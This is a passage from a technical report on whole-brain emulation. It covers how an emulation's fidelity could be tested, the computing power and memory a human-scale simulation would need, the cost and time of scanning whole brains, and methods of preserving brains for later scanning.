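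In their 2026 paper on the simulated fish, Lueckmann and colleagues propose testing models mainly on perturbations or on kinds of stimulus absent from the training data. They also propose giving models the activity of sensory neurons as input, rather than making it part of what models must predict. When they ran the true circuit's own equations without sensory input, the equations did worse than simply assuming that activity stays at its recent average. A test that omits sensory input can therefore rank a correct model below a crude one.

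Six kinds of test would give a fuller picture of a model's fidelity. The table lists them with the most relevant results so far.

| Test | Results so far |
|---|---|
| Predict activity kept back from training | Good in mouse visual cortex. In zebrafish, the video model's correlations average 0.15 to 0.19 |
| Predict responses to new kinds of stimulus | Good in mouse visual cortex. In zebrafish, the video model led the other models only one step ahead |
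| Predict the effects of activating or silencing neurons | In the fly, 10 of 11 predicted triggers of feeding movements were right. A worm model based on wiring failed |
| Behave realistically in a body | Fly and worm models move realistically, but trained controllers may account for much of it |
| Match one individual better than others of its species | Nobody has shown this for a whole brain |
| Learn as the animal does over days | Nobody has shown this for a whole brain |

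Perturbations are especially informative about causes. Realistic behaviour is weaker evidence unless modellers also show that random wiring does worse.

To test whether models capture individuals, researchers could build one for each of ten animals, record how the animals respond to something new, and ask an independent team to match the models to the animals. Guessing would match all ten correctly about once in 3.6 million attempts. The researchers would first have to check that each animal's responses stay recognisably its own from one day to the next, because otherwise even perfect models would fail the test.

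The zebrafish results do not settle this. Lueckmann and colleagues expect models trained on ZAPBench to do worse on other fish, but this could be because the models have learned features specific to that recording rather than to the fish.

A test of learning would give the model and the animal the same experiences for several days, then compare how their behaviour and brain activity had changed. An emulation that could not change with experience would fail. Minnick's simulated flies learned to avoid an odour, but the test did not compare their learning with that of particular living flies.

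### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model cannot predict a brain's responses perfectly, because the brain responds differently each time it receives the same stimulus. The noise ceiling is the best score a perfect model could be expected to get. Researchers can estimate it by repeatedly showing an animal one stimulus.

Suppose a neuron's activity has a repeatable part with variance S and a random part with variance R. The correlation between two repeats is then

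r = S / (S + R)

A perfect model would predict the repeatable part exactly. Its correlation with any one recording would be √r, because the prediction contains no noise of its own. If two repeats correlate at 0.36, the ceiling is √0.36 = 0.60. A model that scores 0.45 has reached

0.45 / 0.60 = 75 percent

of what is possible. For a more reliable neuron with a ceiling of 0.90, the same 0.45 would be only 50 percent.

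The ceiling also depends on how researchers calculate the score. Comparing the model with the average of ten repeats instead of a single recording would cancel much of the noise and raise the ceiling from 0.60 to about 0.92. Scores from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both report their ceilings.

An emulation is also harder to score because it should be as noisy as the brain it copies. A single run of a perfect emulation of this neuron would correlate with the recording at only 0.36, the same as two repeats from the animal, so the imperfect model that scored 0.45 would appear more accurate. Testers can avoid this by averaging many runs of the emulation, which would raise its score to 0.60. They should also check that single runs vary as much as the animal's responses do. Lueckmann and colleagues suggest adding measures of this sort to ZAPBench, such as whether predicted activity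 fluctuates at realistic speeds.

Immer and colleagues explain that the ZAPBench experiment repeated its stimuli too few times to estimate the best correlation a model could achieve. Their correlation of 0.19 could therefore be far below that limit or fairly close to it. The forecasts in *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* (2025) were informative only for a limited time ahead, which could reflect either weak models or the brain's own variability.

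A ceiling based on repeats can also be too low. An animal may respond differently the second time because it is hungrier or less alert, or because it has learned something. A good emulation should reproduce these effects, but if researchers count them as noise, a model that leaves them out can seem close to perfect.

### Why a human emulation would be hardest to check

Most of these tests would be difficult or impossible in a person. Doctors sometimes place electrodes in the brains of patients with epilepsy, but these record from a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Nobody could ethically switch thousands of a healthy person's neurons on and off to see whether a model predicts the results. Because the scan would destroy the brain, testers would have to collect all their data from it beforehand. They could not check the emulation's surprising responses against the original, or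 compare how the two learned after the scan.

That leaves mainly behaviour, and friends and relatives might be easy to fool. People, unlike mice, can answer questions about themselves, but a language model trained on someone's messages might also sound convincing. A better test would use memories that the person had never written down. Before the scan, the person could answer 100 questions about such memories and seal the answers, then answer the same questions again a month later. If the two sets agreed on 90 questions, 90 would be a rough noise ceiling. An emulation that matched 72 of the original answers would reach 80 percent of that ceiling, while a model that chose at random among ten plausible answers to each question would match about 10.

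A high score would be strong evidence that the emulation had kept the person's memories, but much weaker evidence that it handled new situations, moods or relationships as the person would have. To judge that, testers would have to rely on how well the same procedure had worked in animals, where they could have checked it against recordings and perturbations, although animal experiments could not show whether the procedure preserves language.

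## Computing power and memory needed to run a brain

The computing power and memory needed to emulate a human brain depend mainly on how detailed the model must be, which nobody yet knows. But once modellers choose a level of detail, they can estimate both with simple arithmetic and compare parts of the estimate with simulations that have already run on supercomputers.

### How to build an estimate

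Most simulations advance in small time steps, typically of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps for each second of brain time. At every step the computer updates each neuron and each synapse. Engineers measure computing speed in FLOP/s, the number of additions, multiplications and similar operations on decimal numbers that a machine performs each second. To keep pace with a living brain, a computer needs

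FLOP/s = (neurons × operations per neuron + synapses × operations per synapse) × steps per second

Zanichelli and colleagues apply this to two kinds of model. The simpler one has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses whose effect rises and fades after each spike. The more detailed one has five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and Tsodyks-Markram synapses, which briefly weaken or strengthen with use. Neither includes lasting plasticity, so both would be frozen emulations.

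By their figures, a five-compartment neuron takes 345 operations per step and a Tsodyks-Markram synapse takes 8. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and about 170 trillion synapses, so the detailed model needs

(8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 345 + 1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8) × 10⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

Each synapse takes little computation to update, but there are about 2,000 synapses for every neuron, so they account for 98 percent of the total computation.

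Synapses also take up nearly all the memory. A 32-bit number occupies 4 bytes. A Tsodyks-Markram synapse needs five such numbers, or 20 bytes. Three of them change, one stores the synapse's full strength, and one identifies the receiving neuron. A simple synapse needs four numbers, or 16 bytes.

The table applies this method to three animals, assuming four operations per step for each simple neuron and synapse. Nobody has counted all the synapses in a mouse's brain, so the figure of 230 billion assumes the whole brain has the same synapse density as the MICrONS sample.

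| Brain | Synapses | Point neurons: FLOP/s | Point neurons: memory | Five compartments: FLOP/s | Five compartments: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 50 million | 2 × 10¹² | 0.8 gigabytes | 4.5 × 10¹² | 1 gigabyte |
| Mouse | 230 billion | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 3.7 terabytes | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ | 4.6 terabytes |
| Human | 170 trillion | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 2.7 petabytes | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 3.4 petabytes |

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a single modern GPU (a graphics processor, the usual chip for AI) could run a fly brain. A mouse brain would need a fairly small cluster of GPUs, and a human brain would need a very large one.

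Giving each neuron five compartments adds little computation, because most of the difference between the two models comes from the synapses. But a neuron with 500 compartments would need about 100 times as much computation as one with five. At that level of detail, the neurons of a human brain would need 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, more than the synapses.

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave a much wider range for the human brain, because it covered nearly all their levels of detail:

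| Roadmap level | FLOP/s for a human brain |
|---|---|
| 3, groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| 4, spiking neural network | 10¹⁸ |
| 5, electrophysiology | 10²² |
| 6, metabolome | 10²⁵ |
| 7, proteome | 10²⁶ |
| 8, states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| 9, distribution of complexes | 10³⁰ |
| 10, single molecules | 10⁴³ |

The point-neuron estimate is within a factor of ten of the roadmap's estimate for level 4. The five-compartment estimate is about 700 times lower than the roadmap's estimate for level 5, partly because five compartments are a very coarse version of that level. If an emulation had to track proteins, no computer now in prospect could run it.

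In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith reached a much lower figure. He thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. But that software could work quite differently from a brain, so his estimate is weak evidence of how much computing power an emulation needs.

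### Why memory limits more than arithmetic

Nvidia's H100, a GPU that AI companies have bought in large numbers, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. To hold the synapses of the detailed human model takes

(1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 20 bytes) / (80 × 10⁹ bytes) = 42,500 chips

The chips also have to read those synapses from memory. If a program updates every synapse at every step, it must read at least 16 bytes per synapse 10,000 times a second, or 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes a second in all. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes a second, so this would take about 9 million chips, compared with about 210,000 for the arithmetic alone.

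Chip designers have worsened this imbalance by improving arithmetic faster than memory access or the links between chips. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a threefold rise in peak computing speed every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for the speed of reading memory and 1.4-fold for the speed of links between chips. Over 20 years, those rates multiply computing speed by about 59,000, memory speed by about 110 and link speed by about 29.

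Spikes use a supercomputer's network inefficiently because they make such small messages. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a human-scale simulation on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The simulation's average message was 357 bytes, but the network works efficiently only with messages of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Each of the program's processes also had to send spikes to about 19,000 others on average. Feng and colleagues bundled messages going the same way and sent spikes early when the brain's own delays left time to spare. The whole program ran 59 to 262 percent faster than it did with standard methods, but still at only about 1 percent of the processors' peak speed.

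Links also limit how much faster than a living brain an emulation could run. A message takes 1.07 microseconds to cross one link in LineShine, but at 100 times real time, an entire 0.1-millisecond step would have to finish in 1 microsecond.

### What event-driven updating saves and plasticity adds

Most of the operations in a step-by-step simulation update synapses between spikes. If neurons fire once a second on average, a synapse receives one spike in 10,000 steps. Between spikes, its stock of transmitter recovers along a known curve. An event-driven program therefore updates the synapse only when a spike arrives, using the elapsed time to calculate how much the stock has recovered. This takes roughly 100 operations per simulated second, compared with 80,000 when the synapse is updated at every step. The program must still calculate the receiving neuron's input current at every step, but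 it can keep a single running total for currents that fade at the same rate.

The table compares the two methods for the detailed human model.

| What the chips must do | H100s needed, updating at every step | H100s needed, event-driven |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 210,000 | 4,700 |
| Read the synapses | 9 million | 12,000 to 36,000 |
| Hold the synapses | 42,500 | 42,500 |

The range for reading accounts for chips fetching scattered data at only 10 to 30 percent of full speed. After the change, memory capacity determines the size of the machine.

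Zanichelli and colleagues expect event-driven methods to cut computing needs by several orders of magnitude. With the computing estimates used here, the reduction is only about 44-fold, because the program still updates five-compartment neurons at every step. Hodgkin-Huxley equations are hard to convert to events because their variables change continuously. Event-driven methods also save less computation when neurons fire often, and GPU software still supports them poorly.

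Plasticity adds little arithmetic if synapses change only when spikes arrive. At one spike a second, a rule that takes 100 operations per spike would add about 5 percent to the event-driven total. Plasticity adds much more to memory, because the simulation has to store each synapse's recent spikes, its calcium level and whether a change has become permanent. Four more numbers per synapse would raise the total to 6.1 petabytes, the memory of about 76,500 H100s. A rule that tracked calcium closely between spikes would also need far more arithmetic.

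AI companies already own enough chips for a human brain emulation. Colossus, an xAI cluster, began with about 100,000 H100s and 8 petabytes of fast memory, enough for two frozen human emulations or one that could learn. It would run a brain model below its advertised speed of over 10²⁰ FLOP/s, because chips reach such speeds by multiplying large, dense tables of numbers, whereas a brain model mostly makes small updates to scattered synapses. At their ordinary 32-bit speed, 100,000 H100s provide about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, half of what the detailed model needs without event-driven updating.

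The *AI 2027* forecast, published in 2025, projected that the world's AI chips would equal about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. If used only for brain emulation, they could run roughly 900 frozen emulations or 500 with plasticity. The conversion is rough because the forecast compares chips by speed, not memory. At $2 an hour per H100, one frozen emulation would cost about $85,000 an hour, which is far too expensive for routine use, but a government or a large company could afford it.

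### The largest simulations so far

The most detailed large simulation is of a mouse cortex. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese partners announced that they had run it on Fugaku, Japan's leading supercomputer. The simulation has over 9 million neurons, each with hundreds of compartments, as well as 26 billion synapses and 86 connected brain regions. One second of brain activity took at most 32 seconds to compute, according to GeekWire. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute said that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time.

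Arkhipov told GeekWire that Fugaku could also hold a model of a macaque's brain, which has 6 billion neurons. He added that being able to run a model doesn't make it complete or accurate. The mouse model has no plasticity or neuromodulators and only a rough version of the senses. The team built it from databases of cell types and of connections between regions, not from a connectome.

Human-scale simulations use much simpler neurons. The Digital Brain, from Fudan University in Shanghai, has up to 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses and ran on 14,012 GPUs, according to *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022). It ran roughly 120 times slower than real time. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes the same platform, which uses integrate-and-fire neurons with four types of synapse and takes its large-scale structure from brain scans.

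CerebroSim, the simulation on LineShine, is the largest so far, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Feng and colleagues do not report how fast it runs compared with real time. They divided the brain into about 20,000 blocks and used MRI scans to set the number of neurons in each block and the probability of connections between blocks. Blocks average about 870,000 neurons in the cortex and about 46 million elsewhere. The scans do not show which individual neurons connect, so the program picked the connections at random. It also drew the strengths and delays of the synapses from bell curves.

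Random wiring also saves memory. A program can recreate a neuron's random connections from a short "seed" whenever the neuron fires, instead of storing them. In a test on part of the brain, combining this method with a compressed index cut CerebroSim's memory use to 21.8 percent of the original. An emulation could not use this method for connections measured in a real brain, because no seed would reproduce them. It would also have to store synapses that learn, because each one's strength depends on its history.

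A group centred on the Jülich Research Centre in Germany does store each synapse. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) simulated 230 million neurons with 2.59 trillion random connections on 1,024 GPUs. Each GPU held 2.53 billion synapses in 64 gigabytes, or at most 25 bytes per synapse, which suggests that 20 bytes is realistic.

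Futurism's *Computer Brain* reports that Golosio and colleagues demonstrated that a network the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, could run on JUPITER, Europe's fastest supercomputer. Their paper gives that size as a projection. To estimate the needs of larger machines, they had a few processors build their share of a huge network without building the rest, and no neurons fired in those tests. They still need efficient ways to load a measured connectome from a file.

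| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | Up to 32 times slower than real time |
| Macaque visual areas, Golosio and colleagues | 4.1 million | 24 billion | Point | About 15 times slower |
| Random network, Golosio and colleagues | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | Point | Slower than real time |
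| Digital Brain, Fudan | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | About 120 times slower |
| CerebroSim, LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | Not reported |

RIKEN, the institute that runs Fugaku, also exhibited a human-scale simulation of about 86 billion neurons at Expo 2025 in Osaka.

None of these simulations is an emulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum standard, because modellers used statistical rules to fill in the connections between individual neurons. They are good evidence that computers can handle the number of neurons and synapses in a human brain, though not yet in real time. A real connectome might be harder to run because the program would have to store all of it. But it might also be easier in one respect, because Golosio and colleagues point out that most cortical connections are short, so engineers could place neighbouring neurons on the same chip and send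 fewer messages between chips.

### Neuromorphic hardware

Neuromorphic computers borrow design ideas from the brain. A GPU keeps synapses in large memory banks, fetches them in blocks and performs the same operation on many numbers at once. A neuromorphic chip usually has many small processors, each with its own memory for a group of neurons. The processors exchange spikes as tiny packets over a dedicated network and do little work when no spikes arrive. In principle, this design suits brain models well because it uses event-driven updating by default and moves less data.

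Designers of neuromorphic chips differ in how much flexibility they give up for efficiency. SpiNNaker2, developed in Dresden and Manchester, has 152 small general-purpose processors on each chip, so modellers can program almost any neuron or learning rule. Intel's Loihi 2 uses more specialised circuits, which save energy but restrict numerical precision and the kinds of synapse it can model. Zhejiang University's Darwin chips are also specialised for spiking neurons. In 2025 the university announced a machine with 960 of these chips, which supports over 2 billion neurons and more than 100 billion synapses and draws about 2,000 watts.

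Neuromorphic computers fall further short of a human brain in synapses than in neurons. Hala Point, Intel's largest Loihi 2 system, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, or about 111 synapses per neuron. Seventy-five such systems would have enough neurons for a human brain, but it would take about 1,300 to provide 170 trillion synapses. At up to 2,600 watts each, those 1,300 systems would draw about 3.5 megawatts, compared with about 30 megawatts for 42,500 H100s. Part of this difference in power arises because Hala Point's synapses are simpler than the 20-byte ones in the GPU estimate.

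Measured gains from neuromorphic hardware on the same task have been smaller and less lasting. *Constructive community race* (2025) reviews results for a standard model of a small patch of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. In 2018 Sacha van Albada and colleagues found that the original SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic machine, had to run this model about 20 times slower than real time to match the accuracy of ordinary software, and saved no energy. Oliver Rhodes and colleagues then rewrote the program and reached real time with roughly a tenth of the energy. By 2022 Anno Kurth and colleagues had run the model faster than real time on conventional processors, using about as much energy as the neuromorphic machines. Another study in the review found that a gaming GPU ran the model faster than a data-centre GPU.

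A newer approach is to calculate inside the memory, so that data hardly moves. In *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'*, Chik (2026) reports on a Peking University chip of this kind, which its designers say can model complex brain structures in real time. The 478-fold figure is a maximum, relative to Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020. Emulating a human brain would also require connecting enough of these chips to hold petabytes of synapses, and the links between them could again become the bottleneck.

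## Preserving and scanning a whole mouse or human brain

Even with a computer that can hold 170 trillion synapses, emulating a person would require first measuring that person's synapses. The blocks of brain mapped so far are about a cubic millimetre. A mouse brain is roughly 500 times that size, a round figure used by planners, and a human brain is about 1.2 million times that size. Nobody has scanned a whole mouse or human brain finely enough to follow every neuron, so all figures for whole brains are projections from much smaller samples.

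### How much data a scan would produce

A millimetre is a million nanometres, so with voxels 10 nm wide, a cubic millimetre contains

(10⁶ / 10)³ = 10¹⁵ voxels

At 2 bytes per voxel, a scan of a mouse brain would produce 10¹⁸ bytes, or 1 exabyte (a million terabytes). A human brain, at 1.0 to 1.4 million mm³, would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (2,000 to 2,800 exabytes). Storing the synapses in a model of that brain would take only about 3 petabytes, nearly a million times less.

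Collins and colleagues assume coarser voxels, 18 nm wide, and 1 byte per voxel. This reduces the totals to 86 petabytes for a mouse brain and 206 exabytes for a human brain. At the 2023 hard disk price of $11 per terabyte, the disks would cost about $940,000 for the mouse and $2.3 billion for the human.

Payne gives a much higher figure, over $1 billion to keep one mouse's raw images in the cloud. Higher-resolution images and recurring storage fees could explain most of the difference. At $20 per terabyte a month, an exabyte costs $240 million a year to store, so the total passes $1 billion in just over four years.

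Laboratories could avoid most of this cost by compressing the images as they arrive. Collins and colleagues cite a program that shrank electron microscope images up to 128-fold without making them much harder to trace. That would reduce their total for a human brain to 1.6 exabytes, or about $18 million of disks. But laboratories couldn't recover the discarded detail if better tracing software later needed it, because the microscope would have destroyed the tissue.

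### How long the microscopes would take

The table gives the time a single microscope would need to image each brain. The last row combines two techniques that nobody has yet used together at this resolution.

| Method | Mouse (years) | Human (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Electron, 61 beams (Shapson-Coe) | 438 | 1.05 million |
| Electron, steered beam (Zheng) | about 200 | about 490,000 |
| Electron, 91 beams, 10 nm voxels | 80 to 160 | 190,000 to 380,000 |
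| Expansion, spinning disk (Tavakoli) | about 390 | about 940,000 |
| Expansion, lattice light sheet (hypothetical) | 4.7 | about 11,400 |

The steered-beam figures allow for downtime, so they are higher than Collins and colleagues' own.

Existing electron microscopes are fast enough to image a whole mouse brain. Two hundred steered-beam instruments, which would cost about $100 million, could do it in about a year. The same instruments would need about 2,400 years to image a human brain. Finishing a human brain in ten years would require about 49,000 instruments, at a cost of $24 billion.

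The light-sheet method would need only about 1,140 microscopes to scan a human brain in ten years, at a cost of roughly $340 million. It is based on work by Wang and colleagues, who expanded part of a mouse's brain twofold in a gel that ultraviolet light dissolves. They imaged the top layer, dissolved it, and moved on to the next, so they did not have to cut the tissue. In 10 days they imaged the whole olfactory bulb, which measured 259 mm³ after expansion. They could follow axons, but the images were too coarse to show some dendrites and synapses.

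Collins and colleagues assume that expanding the tissue 4.5-fold would solve this. Their estimate allows for the larger sample having about 11 times the volume. But the dye would also be 11 times more dilute, so each image might need a longer exposure unless chemists found a brighter stain. Engineers would also have to cut up a human brain, because it would be over 3.5 metres long at the 24-fold expansion that some methods use.

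A coarser scan would be much faster. The Allen Institute has a light-sheet microscope that can image 50 cubic centimetres of expanded tissue a day. At 24-fold expansion, it would take about 900 years to image a human brain, or one year with 900 microscopes. The voxels would be 42 × 42 × 104 nm, which Collins and colleagues consider too coarse for tracing every neuron.

Protein barcodes might make up for some of the lost resolution, since E11 Bio's barcoding method, PRISM, uses voxels only slightly smaller than the coarser scan's. But neurons have to be alive to make the barcode proteins, so doctors would need to deliver viruses carrying the genes throughout a person's brain before death, which is difficult even in mice.

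### What a mouse connectome would cost

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, estimated the cost of mapping a mouse brain with electron microscopes. Payne reproduces its figures in a chart:

| Step | Cost | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $300 million | 5 years |
| Aligning and tracing | $800 million | 2 years |
| Proofreading | $7 billion to $21 billion | 7 to 15 years |

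The total is $8.1 billion to $22.1 billion. The proofreading figure is rough, because the chart also gives an annual cost of $2 billion, which would come to $14 billion to $30 billion over the same period.

In December 2024, Payne predicted that E11 Bio's methods could make a mouse connectome at least 100 times cheaper within five years. Eliminating proofreading would make it only 7 to 20 times cheaper, because the other steps would still cost $1.1 billion. Payne also expects light microscopes to cut the cost of imaging by a factor of 10, and more efficient software to cut the cost of tracing by a factor of 10 to 100. Imaging and tracing together would then cost $38 million to $110 million.

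Even with those savings, proofreading would have to become well over 100 times cheaper to reach Payne's target. In E11 Bio's own test, barcodes let software trace eight times as far before making an error. Google's PATHFINDER has come closer to the target. Januszewski and Rieger's figures imply about 3,400 person-years of proofreading for a mouse brain, which would cost $170 million at $50,000 a year. With Payne's figures for the other steps, the whole project would be about 30 to 100 times cheaper than Wellcome's estimate. But Google developed PATHFINDER for electron microscope images, and Payne's savings on imaging depend on light microscopes, so a project might not get both.

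E11 Bio planned to increase the volume it images about tenfold each year. Starting from the hundredth of a cubic millimetre in its first test, it would reach 500 mm³ in

log₁₀(500 / 0.01) ≈ 4.7 years

if nothing slowed it down. Payne adds that once the methods and microscopes exist, each further mouse connectome might cost tens of millions of dollars, or perhaps only $10 million.

### From a mouse to a human

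Finished or nearly finished maps provide another way to estimate the cost. Recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At that rate, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion.

The mouse figure is close to the low end of Wellcome's range, partly by coincidence. Mammalian neurons take far longer to proofread than a young fish's, so the same methods would cost more per neuron, but newer software lowers that cost.

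For a human connectome to cost $10 billion, the price would have to fall to about 12 cents per neuron. Payne's most optimistic estimate for later mouse connectomes is 14 cents per neuron. But human neurons are more spread out, and many costs depend on volume. A human brain has 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, so at the same cost per unit of volume, a $10 million mouse connectome would correspond to a $24 billion human one.

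AI can reduce the costs of aligning and compressing images, tracing neurons and proofreading much more than the other costs, because these are all computing tasks. If software did all the proofreading, imaging would become the main expense for a human brain. Scaling Wellcome's figure of $300 million for imaging a mouse brain by volume gives $720 billion for a human one. Newer microscopes should greatly lower that figure, but someone would still have to build and run thousands of them.

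Software cannot make a stain soak into tissue faster. If technicians cut a human brain into 1.2 million cubes, each a millimetre wide, and spent an hour and a half handling each one, the work would take 1.8 million hours, or 900 person-years. Robots would have to do the same physical work. Collins and colleagues calculate that 200 automatic slicers could cut up a mouse brain in under two days but would need over 11 years for a human one. AI might help engineers design faster machines, and a laboratory with enough money could process many cubes at once, but even a single batch takes several days to expand and stain.

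The cuts between cubes can also cause errors in tracing axons. A straight axon 100 mm long would cross about 100 cuts. If software matched the two sides of each cut correctly 99 percent of the time, the chance of matching the axon correctly at every cut would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. Larger cubes would require fewer cuts, but chemicals would take longer to soak into them.

### Fixation and vitrification

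Scanning a human brain would take years, but a brain begins to deteriorate within minutes of the heart stopping. Without oxygen, its cells can no longer pump ions, so they swell, and enzymes start to break them down. Technicians would therefore have to preserve the whole brain before scanning it. Some people also want their brains preserved now, in the hope that a later generation will be able to scan or revive them.

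McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Structural brain preservation*, review the main methods. Most start with an aldehyde, such as formaldehyde or glutaraldehyde, which forms chemical bridges between neighbouring proteins and turns the contents of cells into a firm gel. Glutaraldehyde does this within minutes of reaching a cell. It kills the cell but leaves most of its large molecules in place. It can also change their shapes, which might prevent antibodies from recognising them in a later scan. Ions shift across the cell membrane, but typical values might be good enough for their concentrations, as for those of neuromodulators.

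The fixative works best when a pump pushes it through the blood vessels, because no cell is far from a capillary. If technicians only soak the brain in fixative, the depth d that it reaches grows with the square root of time:

d = k√t

where k depends on the chemical and the tissue. If the fixative reaches a depth of 5 mm in the first day, it needs 25 days to reach 25 mm. Cells deep in the brain may decay before it arrives, though refrigeration slows the damage.

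Brain banks keep fixed brains in liquid for decades, and the cells often still look intact under a microscope. But some molecules drift or change over time, so people who want to preserve a brain for a century or more often add cold storage. Ice crystals would tear the membranes, so technicians first replace much of the water with a cryoprotectant, a chemical similar to antifreeze. With enough cryoprotectant, the liquid hardens into a glass when cooled instead of forming crystals, a process called vitrification.

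Cryoprotectants enter the brain slowly because the walls of its blood vessels keep out many substances. Meanwhile, the cryoprotectants draw water out of the tissue. In unfixed brains, this shrinks the tissue severely and distorts neurons so much that researchers have struggled to trace them.

In 2015 Aurelia Song, then publishing under the surname McIntyre, and Gregory Fahy described a way around this, called aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation. They first fixed the brain with glutaraldehyde, so that it could withstand a slow increase in cryoprotectant without being crushed, and added a detergent to make the vessel walls leakier. Then they pumped in the cryoprotectant, ethylene glycol, and cooled the brain until it turned to glass.

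The method won two prizes from the Brain Preservation Foundation, a nonprofit that the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth started in 2010. Entrants had to preserve the connections throughout the brain in a way that should last at least a century. The method won the first prize in February 2016 for a rabbit brain, narrowly beating a Max Planck team, according to the foundation's *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain*. It won the second in 2018 for a pig brain.

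*Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* (Song, 2026) describes the judging. Hayworth watched Song preserve, vitrify and rewarm both brains over three days, and sealed the samples with tamper-proof stickers whenever he left them. He then imaged samples from randomly chosen regions at 8 and 16 nm. Hayworth and Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist who later worked on FlyWire, traced neurons through the images.

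Random samples are good evidence that most of a brain is intact but can miss small areas of damage. If judges examined 30 samples, they would miss damage to a tenth of the brain only 4 percent of the time (0.9³⁰), but they would miss damage to 1 percent of it 74 percent of the time. In a human brain, that 1 percent could contain more than a trillion synapses.

### Damage from delay

Song fixed the prize-winning brains while the animals were anaesthetised and their hearts were still beating. In every jurisdiction known to McKenzie, Wowk and colleagues (*Biostasis*, 2024), preservation teams must wait until a person is declared legally dead. By then some blood vessels may have closed, which prevents the fixative from reaching the tissue they supply.

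Song co-founded Nectome, a company that sells brain preservation, and has published an unfavourable result from the company's work. Song pumped preservatives through the body of a 46-year-old man with motor neurone disease about 90 minutes after the man died by assisted suicide. Song considers the man's brain the best-preserved whole human brain in existence, but some regions received no preservative, and Hayworth judged that nobody could trace the neurons in one region that did.

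Longer delays are common in brain banks. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* reports a case in which doctors removed a woman's brain 20 hours after her death and soaked it in fixative for two weeks. Synapses were still visible in a small sample, but holes had formed throughout the surrounding tissue. *How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?*, a systematic review, describes a brain bank's experience with 77 donors. Fixative reached less of the brain as the delay increased, although it still reached parts of some brains six to eight days after death. But getting fixative into a brain does not show that its fine structure had survived the delay.

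Brain tissue that looks damaged under an electron microscope may still hold some information about its original structure. McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues argue that a hole may only have pushed fibres aside, and that fragments of a broken membrane stay nearby for a while. Future software might work out the original structure from what is left, but nobody has shown this for whole neurons. Researchers could test the idea by preserving one half of an animal's brain immediately and the other half after a delay, then checking whether software could reconstruct the wiring of both halves equally accurately.

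### Nectome's twelve-minute limit

Nectome has focused on shortening the delay between death and preservation. Its researchers concluded from experiments on rats that preservation must begin within 12 minutes of death, after the animal has received a blood thinner. In pigs, they completed the surgery in four and a half minutes. *Less Dead* (Song, 2026) announced the results in March, along with advance sales to the public. Clients would have to be terminally ill and travel to a centre in Oregon for a medically assisted death, because the method does not work as an emergency service.

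Song says the images of the pig brain appear traceable. Nectome also invited Andrew Critch, a co-founder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a charitable fund, to watch it preserve a rat five minutes after the animal's heart stopped. The team kept half the brain at −32 °C and the other half at 60 °C for about 12 hours. Critch picked slices from each half at random and had an outside laboratory image them. After consulting neuroscientists, he judged both halves traceable and almost equally good, and recommended a $550,000 investment in the company.

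This was a more demanding check than most companies arrange, but it involved only one rat. Nor does it directly show that the tissue would last for centuries at −32 °C, the temperature at which Nectome plans to store people. Song equates 12 hours at 60 °C with at least a week at room temperature, which is roughly right if chemical reactions double in speed with every 10 degrees of warming. By the same rule, the test corresponds to

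12 hours × 2^(92/10) ≈ 290 days

at −32 °C. If reactions tripled in speed instead, it would correspond to about 34 years. The tissue may last much longer, since the heat did no visible damage, but the claim of centuries is an extrapolation.

No one has yet published a method that reliably preserves all the connections in a human brain. Nectome's pig results make it plausible that a fast enough team could do so. Brains already fixed without cryoprotectant are harder to preserve, because the cryoprotectant has to soak in from outside. *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains* reports that soaking takes about 10 months for a human brain, and that tissue frozen too soon showed apparent ice damage.

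Other researchers want to preserve brains without aldehydes, so that the cells might one day work again. In *Ultrastructural and Histological Cryopreservation of Mammalian Brains by Vitrification*, Fahy and colleagues report preserving the fine structure of whole brains this way. Radomski and Vita-More (2026), in *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, note that the same work found shrinkage and damage from cryoprotectant that the team had not fully removed. A separate team vitrified slices of mouse brain and then a whole mouse brain. According to *Scientists Successfully Freeze and Rewarm Mouse Brain Slices*, the neurons kept much of their function after rewarming, but the brain did not fully recover. Emulation does not require living cells, so fixation's clearer images probably matter more.

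### Reading a memory from a preserved brain

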